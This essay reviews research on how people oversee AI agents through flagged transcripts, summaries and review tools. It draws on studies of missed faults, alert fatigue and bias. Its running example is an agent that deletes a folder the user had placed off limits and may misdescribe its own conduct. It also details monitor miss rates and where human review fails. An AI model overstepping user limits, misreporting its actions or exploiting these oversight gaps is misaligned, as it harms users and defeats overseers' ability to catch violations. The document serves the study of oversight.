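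These agents were answering research questions, so the test did not cover permissions or limits. In the folder case, the method would catch nothing unless "spare the finance files" was on the list of requirements. Vineis and colleagues drew up their list from the user's goal at the start of the run, before a limit like the one at step 57 would exist. They also describe a version that can add requirements during the run.

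### What courts ask of a summary

Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, lets parties in US federal cases use a summary to prove the contents of admissible records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024 settled a disagreement among appeals courts, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024). A judge can now admit the summary as evidence whether or not anyone has introduced the records behind it.

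In return, the party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order that party to bring them to court.

The new Rule 107, which took effect the same day, covers charts, diagrams and other aids that only help people understand evidence or argument. Under *Article I · General Provisions*, such an aid is not evidence. A judge may allow it unless the risk of misleading the jury, or a similar danger, substantially outweighs its usefulness. Jurors can't take it into their deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

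The same chart could fall under either rule, depending on its purpose. A table of every delete command in a transcript, with its step number and path, resembles a Rule 1006 summary because it lists what the record contains. A timeline headed "How the agent ignored its user" would probably be an illustrative aid at best, because its heading is argumentative. A review packet could put counts and quotations in one part and any interpretation in another, labeled with the name of the person or model responsible for it.

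The agent's self-report belongs with the interpretation, since the agent is describing its own conduct. But if the monitor suspects that the agent deceived the user, the self-report is the conduct under review, and the reviewer needs its exact words and the tool results that contradict them.

### Reports with links to the transcript

Access to the originals is more useful when the summary shows where to look. Pilditch and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the software organisation Meridian Labs, built Transect to produce such reports from very long runs. It works in five stages:

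1. **Ingest.** Transect numbers the main agent's outputs, so that everything it extracts later shares one timeline.
2. **Select.** The analyst chooses which task and which attempts at it to examine.
3. **Scan.** Ordinary code collects recorded facts, such as operators' messages, compactions and token use. Models then label what the agent was doing, using categories that the analyst has defined.
4. **Store.** Transect saves the results in tables, along with the settings that produced them.
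5. **Render.** It turns the tables into a report in which each label and event links to its place in the transcript.

The case study is the machine-learning run of almost 13 million tokens mentioned earlier, in which an agent had to write a research paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, so a summary of the main agent's own work would have left out most of the transcript.

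The report showed a long opening stretch spent mostly on permissions and tools, and later much drafting and self-review. Models labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues treat that number cautiously because each output received one main label, so an idea that came up during other work would not show. A reviewer should be equally cautious with a timeline that contains no label for "asked permission".

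The labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked each sub-agent to do, which may not be what it did. If a monitor flags a sub-agent's action, the label is therefore no evidence that the sub-agent stayed within its instructions.

The labelling model labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. The model was fairly consistent, but it could have been consistently wrong. Only a comparison with independent human labels would show whether its labels were correct.

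Pilditch and colleagues also warn that analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing the judge model, the categories, and whether to label single tool calls or whole chains of actions. Different combinations can lead to different findings, even when each choice is reasonable. Transect records these choices and lets users test whether renaming a category changes the results. For a flagged deletion, it could matter whether the available label is "clean-up" or "data loss". A developer would do better to settle on the categories before seeing the case and to try neutral names.

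Transect runs on Inspect Scout, a more general toolkit for scanning and querying transcripts, whose users have to combine the results themselves. Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, is better suited to questions about many runs, such as why one version of a model fails more often than another. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, and a "reading plan" lets users trace a claim back to those runs. But each step of the analysis can cite only what it received directly, not the sources cited in an earlier step, so if a model summarises other summaries, its links may lead to those summaries instead of the transcript.

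### When a reviewer can rely on a summary

A summary is useful for finding the passages that matter, and mistakes at this stage usually do little harm, since a link to an irrelevant step wastes about a minute of the reviewer's time. The summary should be based on the full record, not the agent's self-report. Statements about what the agent did should link to tool results, and statements about what it was allowed to do should link to the user's own messages. The writer should also list any parts of the run it did not read, including sub-agents' files.

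The reviewer should read the original whenever the verdict depends on exact wording or the order of events. For example, the summary "The user restricted access to finance files" could describe a ban on deleting them or a ban on opening them. The reviewer should also read the original when the agent is the only source for a statement.

A link to a single step can't support a claim that something never happened, such as "the agent never asked for confirmation". Someone has to search the whole record for such a request, and the packet should say how they searched.

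Clearing an agent from a summary is riskier than blaming it. If a summary accuses the agent of deleting protected files, the reviewer can check the accusation against the ban on deleting them, the file listing and the command. If a summary says the deletion was permitted, the reviewer can confirm the permission but not that the writer included every limit on it. Including all the user's instructions and using a second selector both reduce the risk that a limit is left out.

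In the folder case, the reviewer should read the half-dozen key passages in the original. A summary can cover the rest, though even a careful one may hide an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that summarising groups of steps shortens a record but can conceal mistakes in carrying them out. For a serious accusation, a developer may want someone to read the entire transcript, provided that people who read entire transcripts do notice what is wrong.

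## What people catch when they read the full trace

People given an agent's full transcript often miss what is wrong with it. In the two experiments that measured this most directly, participants missed about half of the faults or more, and many were confident in their verdicts. Researchers often call the transcript a trace, especially when they mean the version users see on screen.

Most of the studies in this section concern whether an agent's work was correct, which is easier to score than whether its conduct was acceptable. The results still help explain how people overlook things in a long record.

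### Wrong answers on the screen

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al.) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser while the screen shows its plan, each action, short summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

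Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. Some people noticed a problem and let it pass, including one who saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

These figures probably overstate how much a careful reviewer would miss. The participants were handling several tasks, and the researchers had picked tasks that sometimes led the agent into errors. They also scored whether the person and the agent got the right result, so a participant who spotted the estimated price but couldn't correct it still counted as a failure.

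### Why a reasonable process reassures people

The second study was closer to a review. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, or replied that they had too little information. They worked from one of three condensed displays, with the full trace available beside it. The first display was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a short text with links to screenshots, and the third listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made.

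| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display used a different set of three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. The samples were also tiny. The percentages for wrong answers imply 23 verdicts per display, so the difference between 39% and 65% is six verdicts.

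Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another thought they would have approached the task similarly.

But a sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. An agent might look up ticket prices, multiply them by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. It goes through the same stages even if it guesses one of the prices, so someone who checks only the stages can't tell a good run from a bad one. The flowchart made the stages prominent, which may be why people caught the fewest wrong answers with it.

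Checking the process helps when the agent has skipped a stage. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews it was supposed to rely on. Participants also felt lost when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the linked text. The eight participants who ranked the displays put the full trace first for checking an answer, though participants overall liked it least.

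The mere presence of evidence reassured people too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. A review packet full of links could similarly reassure a reviewer who doesn't open them, or who opens them without considering what is missing.

In the deleted-folder case, a reviewer who asks whether the agent went about the job sensibly will probably say yes. The fault lies in a conflict between one sentence at step 57 and one listing at step 188, and the reviewer could read both without connecting them.

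### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

People reached 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (73%) with the plain trace and 37 out of 48 (77%) with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider this difference meaningful. Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the spread in the scores, was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94).

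The published averages imply that participants caught no more wrong answers with the new interface than with the plain trace, 13 of 24 in each case. Both of the extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people had rejected when they used the plain trace.

The new interface raised participants' confidence most when they accepted a wrong answer. In those cases, average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the plain trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The confidence interval for this effect only just excludes zero, but there is a plausible cause. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even if the agent was mistaken, which made the agent's own account look like an independent check. A review packet that ticks off "permission confirmed" based only on the agent's account would have the same problem.

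The interface did seem to save time. People who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few participants this could be chance. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task, which may have narrowed the gap between the two versions. Reviewers can check a ticket price this way, but not whether an agent should have deleted a folder.

Other researchers have had more success with displays, at least for narrower questions. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded traces, half shown as ordinary logs and half as diagrams. They got 76% right with the logs and 95% with the diagrams, and averaged 100 seconds per question with the logs and 44 with the diagrams.

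*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a smaller test of another tool. Twelve people had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run where the agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was 64% with logs and 67% with the tool. Both teams were testing software they had built.

The form of the questions may account for much of the difference. Yan and colleagues' participants chose from listed answers to questions about part of a run, so they knew what they were looking for. The *AgentStepper* participants had to write their own answers, and some of the questions covered the entire run. A flag helps a reviewer somewhat as a pointed question does, by identifying a step to examine, but it doesn't show which of the user's earlier messages could make that step acceptable or forbidden.

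### Checks that could not reveal the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how people checked a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, and two failed the tests supplied with the task. The other two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed those tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants could read and run all the code, and were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

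Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. A reviewer only has to notice a fault, not repair it, so the four cases in which participants recognised a defect but failed to fix it also count. Including them raises the total to 32, or 45%.

| How the participant's check ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
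| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the bug, and neither would a sensible test such as a cancelled charge. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then see that the total wasn't zero.

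Two-thirds of the people who missed a defect had never looked for a specific fault. Transcript reviewers could easily do the same. In the folder case, rereading the deletion and the permission at step 9 is a general check. Confirming that the restoration worked helps assess the harm, but it can't show whether the agent broke a limit. Only a reviewer who asks whether the folder held anything off limits has a reason to compare steps 57 and 188.

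Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve (79%), and they were only slightly more confident about the ones they fixed. A developer therefore can't rely on reviewers to say which of their verdicts need a second look.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness, on average, almost a point higher out of five on the defect they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's work with their own usual standard, since some people gave higher ratings than others.

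Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't establish that slower checking works better. People who resolved defects did spend a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking, but the software couldn't record what they were doing in those pauses.

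Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. This is a reason to choose transcript reviewers who understand the technical work, though they would still need to find out what the user allowed.

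Feedback may also help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, though practice could explain some of the improvement. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the task's actual risks. Their confidence hardly changed.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more watchful and that a single success undid this.

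That is possible, but the second figure, 9%, comes from six people and is suspiciously low. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round, so if the extra watchfulness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to around 39%. Differences between tasks may have contributed to the drop, since resolution rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but with so few people, the adjustment can't rule them out.

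A reviewer of flagged actions is warned before every case, so their situation is more like doing the task right after a visible failure. Reviewers may take the warning less seriously if most flags turn out to be false alarms.

### Supervising an agent while it works

Other studies have looked at people who watch an agent and can stop it. Data & Society's primer *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes overseeing agents as "neither easy, nor natural". An abstract published by the Social Science Research Council lists the primer's requirements for oversight: knowing the system, seeing its actions, controlling it, and intervening in time. A reviewer who arrives after the run can no longer control the system or intervene in time, but has to notice the same things in the record as someone watching live.

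*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites designed to manipulate users, for example with pre-ticked boxes or important terms hidden in long text. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it as an objection. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

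People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising than when alone. Everyone avoided four others both ways, and people avoided the remaining two less often when supervising. The improvement was largest for settings chosen in advance, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided while supervising. For one kind of hidden information, the rate rose only from 20% to 33%. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

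Yet people noticed less while supervising. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They avoided many tricks by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, without working out what was wrong with the page. That is reasonable for a user who can easily abandon a purchase, but a reviewer who treated every surprise as misconduct would often blame agents for harmless behaviour.

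Participants also focused on whatever the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent was making its choices. Someone reading a transcript could similarly examine each file the agent opened without thinking about the one it should have opened first.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people did not become correspondingly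 better at stopping the ones that remained.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A flag marks one such moment for a reviewer. The user's ban at step 57 was an ordinary message when it appeared, and nothing marks it as the message the verdict later depends on.

Interviews give some idea of how people check agents outside experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Few followed their agents' work live, and those who did mostly glanced at it. The form of oversight the developers talked about most was reviewing the result afterwards, and they had developed shortcuts for it.

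Many developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what happened in between didn't matter. This is risky because agents do abandon plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, as did some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. They skimmed file lists, function names and summaries for anything odd. This could catch an unexpected file but would probably miss a forbidden edit to an expected one.

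The developers also tended to trust the agent more when they didn't know the subject. One who didn't know a software library said he usually had to trust the model about it. As a result, people check the agent least when they are least able to spot its mistakes. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can make the same error.

One developer read and approved every line instead of relying on shortcuts, because colleagues would depend on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others relaxed their checks for prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. Reviewers may likewise be more careful when they expect to have to explain their verdict.

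Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. The interviews also relied on self-reports, so they can't show how many errors people missed by taking shortcuts.

### From checking work to judging conduct

Across these studies, people seemed to miss faults more because nothing led them to the relevant detail than because they lacked information. They actively checked plausible things and were satisfied with what they found. Showing them more of the process, or a neater version of it, did not reliably change this.

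With the plain trace, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers but rejected two of 24 right ones. This fits the earlier evidence that people judge by how the visible part looks. The answers in this study looked fine, whereas a flagged deletion looks bad from the start.

The person judging the agent was usually its user, or someone playing the user. Users know what they meant to allow, whereas an outside reviewer has to infer it from the user's messages. Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to excuse small faults. Staff who review flagged transcripts at AI companies have no such stake, but they see only a small fraction of the cases. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 runs a week, drawn from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

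Correctness is also easier to judge than misconduct, because a ticket price is either right or wrong, while a verdict on conduct combines several separate judgements. Even in these simpler tasks, some users changed their minds during the run about what would count as a good result. *DiLLS* (2026) tested a tool for diagnosing failures in groups of agents. It acknowledges having no firm standard for judging whether participants' findings were correct, and instead asked participants to support each finding with evidence from the record.

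One experiment studied something closer to misconduct. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 actions by an assistant, seven of which went beyond what the task needed. Afterwards, they saw a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each as fine, unwanted or unsure. However, they were still judging their own assistant's actions, and a list of actions is much easier to check than a transcript in which nobody has separated out the doubtful steps.

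Outside annotators judge misconduct from full records, but mainly to check whether a model judge is reliable. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people with AI research experience read coding agents' execution logs and decided, for example, whether an agent had changed its environment beyond what the task required. They were instructed to judge only what was in the log, and their majority vote determined the label.

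In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), three annotators judged runs that an automated evaluator had flagged as harmful. They had the full record, a summary and the evaluator's explanation, which is close to a complete review packet. The explanation could have swayed them. Because they checked only flagged runs, they could identify false alarms but not harm the evaluator had missed.

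Both projects treated the annotators' majority vote as the right answer. If two of the three annotators overlook the same instruction late in the transcript, the label is wrong, and nothing in the procedure reveals the error. Neither project describes giving annotators different amounts of the same transcript to see whether their verdicts changed.

No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who saw only the flagged step with reviewers who saw a selected packet or the whole transcript of the same agent run. *AgentStepper* and Yan et al. changed how the record looked, and Chen et al. changed how people supervised the agent.

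Such an experiment could not assume that people who read everything reach the right verdict. In the folder case, someone who read all 340 steps but never connected the ban with the listing would clear the agent, while someone given only the half-dozen key passages might judge it correctly.

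## Why more material can make judgement worse

Every page added to a review packet takes time to read, so a reviewer with a queue of cases may skim or leave other cases unread. Some material can also push the reviewer towards the wrong verdict, because it makes the agent look good or bad without bearing on what the agent was allowed to do. Courts and forensic laboratories have rules for such material, and several of those rules would suit the review of agents.

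### Minutes per case

A team can keep up only if the number of flags per day, multiplied by the time each case takes, fits within the reviewers' hours. If 60 flags arrive each day and four reviewers each have six hours for reading, the team has 24 hours. At 20 minutes a case they need 20 hours, but at 30 minutes they need 30, so unless they hurry, 12 cases go unread every day.

Those times are realistic. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked errors that AI judges had flagged in agents' transcripts. They averaged about 20 minutes per transcript for customer-service tasks and 30 for coding tasks. They could concentrate on the flagged steps, whereas annotating a software-engineering run from scratch takes about two hours, according to earlier work the paper cites.

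Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts every week. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 33,000 hours, or more than 800 people working full time. Reviewing the 50 or so that people read would take about 17 hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* adds that the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in a million, or fewer.

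### Why most flags are false alarms

A team of 800 reviewers would spend most of its time on innocent agents. When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor raises more false alarms than real ones, because it checks far more innocent actions than violations.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates that can illustrate this. It describes a model that decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may run a command without asking the user. In tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The table shows what a monitor with the same error rates would flag among 100,000 actions, at three invented violation rates.

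| Actual violations | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The number of real violations falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the number of false alarms barely changes. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, but false alarms outnumber real violations in the lower rows whatever the exact rate.

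Filtering can greatly reduce how much reviewers have to read. Anthropic's model works in two stages, and the quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were a violation, the first stage would produce nearly 8,600 flags per 100,000 actions, 93 of them real. The slower second stage would reduce the flags to about 480 but miss ten more real violations. At 20 minutes a case, reading time would fall from about 2,860 hours to 160.

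A reviewer who cleared every flag without reading anything would be right 83% of the time in the middle row and 98% of the time in the bottom row. A team's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether it catches violations. Because most flagged agents are innocent, reviewers also learn from experience to expect innocence.

### Rare things are easy to miss

That expectation may affect what they notice. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and tumours.

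Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners show it too. The effect matters for breast screening because cancers are rare there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four per 1,000 women in North America. In one comparison, screening readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

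How often people miss a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, not just on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Likewise, a reviewer who sees unauthorised deletions every week might overlook a kind of case that turns up once a year, such as an agent breaking a limit stated halfway through the run.

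Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck (2007) argued that people often see the target but answer too quickly, and can correct themselves if given the chance. If so, a confirmation step would be an easy fix. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that second chances helped in simple searches but not in difficult ones. Reading a transcript is a difficult search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

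Rarity can also make people judge too harshly. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, asked people to reject unethical research proposals. As the unethical ones became rarer, people started to reject harmless ones. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback helps explain why people sometimes miss rare targets and sometimes widen the category. A reviewer who missed rare violations would clear an agent wrongly, while one who widened the category would blame it wrongly. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will become lenient when violations are rare.

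These tasks are quite different from transcript review. Finding a letter on a screen takes seconds and needs no reasoning, whereas the reviewer in the deleted-folder case has to connect two passages that look harmless separately. Checking AI-drafted messages to patients is more similar. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors and omissions in such drafts and asked physicians to check them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each. The messages were much shorter than an agent's transcript.

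### Alerts, approvals and tired reviewers

Attention also declines during a session. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014) and judged about half to be appropriate. So a high override rate shows that the alerts are poorly targeted, and only some of the overrides are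 mistakes.

In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts who watch company networks for intruders said that many of their alarms had correctly detected something unusual, but that it turned out to be legitimate in that particular organisation. Flags on agents are likely to be similar, since a mass deletion is unusual even when the user asked for it.

Research on code review offers some evidence about how much a reviewer should read at once. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. The exact limit deserves little weight, because large changes may contain fewer defects per line and Cohen's company sold review software. Splitting a transcript into small portions could also backfire,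 because a reviewer who reads the ban at step 57 in the morning might not connect it to the listing at step 188 in the afternoon.

The most direct figures on agents come from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve a command. Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are safe, so most approvals are presumably correct. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they push back when the question seems worth thinking about.

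Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out what people were missing, and had them work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

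Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval could not damage anything they cared about.

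For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. They note that in the permission-policy experiment with 113 participants, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

A reviewer who has cleared 50 cases in a row may be reading as carelessly as a user at the fiftieth approval prompt, though judging is at least the reviewer's main task. The transcript may also contain approvals that the user gave without reading. An agent that relied on one hasn't necessarily exceeded its mandate, but the approval is weak evidence that the user understood what would happen.

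### What helps with the load

Planting test cases is one of the better-supported remedies. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of weapons into real bag scans, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. Becker and colleagues tested a simple version in which students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Adding extra images that always contained a target also improved detection in the ordinary images, from roughly 68% to 75% in two of the experiments, while false alarms hardly changed.

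The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both T and O, but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew their attention towards similar shapes. A developer who planted only unauthorised deletions might therefore train reviewers to notice deletions without helping them notice misleading messages or broken limits.

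Planted cases may also make people more willing to accuse. Chen and Howe compared them with the usual practice in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image. In their second experiment, which used simulated tumours, planted cases raised both hits and false alarms without making people better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers, but the same effect is plausible in agent review, where innocent and guilty actions can look identical. Planting innocent actions that look alarming, as well as guilty ones that look routine, should reduce the risk.

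Several other remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and these also raised false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. Becker and colleagues add that showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help, so a review tool that highlights unread steps may not help either.

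Older work by Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise fatigue, but it is a position paper and doesn't test either measure.

Changing the order of a batch seems less useful. In the English breast-screening programme, two people usually read the same batch of images in the same order, so they might both be tired when they reach the same cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women in which one reader worked through the batch in reverse. The readers found almost the same proportion of cancers either way. Professionals with manageable batches may not tire as fast as the volunteers in laboratory experiments.

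### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still reach an unfair verdict if the packet contains material that biases them. A common example is the result of the action, which can lead the reviewer to judge the decision by how it turned out (outcome bias).

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the doctor's decision more highly when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but outcomes still influenced their ratings.

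Outside an experiment, a bad result can reasonably suggest that someone ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey told students everything the doctor knew, so the students had no such reason to judge by the result. Similarly, a transcript often lets a reviewer look for the warning itself instead of inferring it from the damage.

The experiment also suggests that labelling which steps came after the flagged action, as the rule against hindsight in *Graham v. Connor* would call for, may not be enough. The students already knew that the operation came before the death.

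### When experts know too much about the case

Forensic examiners are supposed to be able to set irrelevant context aside. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The experts didn't recognise their old cases. A colleague told them the prints came from a notorious FBI mistake, which wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one expert still called the prints a match. Three now said they did not match, and one couldn't decide.

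With five people and no comparison group, the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. A DNA study also suggests that knowing about a case can affect an analyst's judgement. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave evidence from a rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Of the 17, one agreed, 12 excluded the suspect, and four found the evidence inconclusive.

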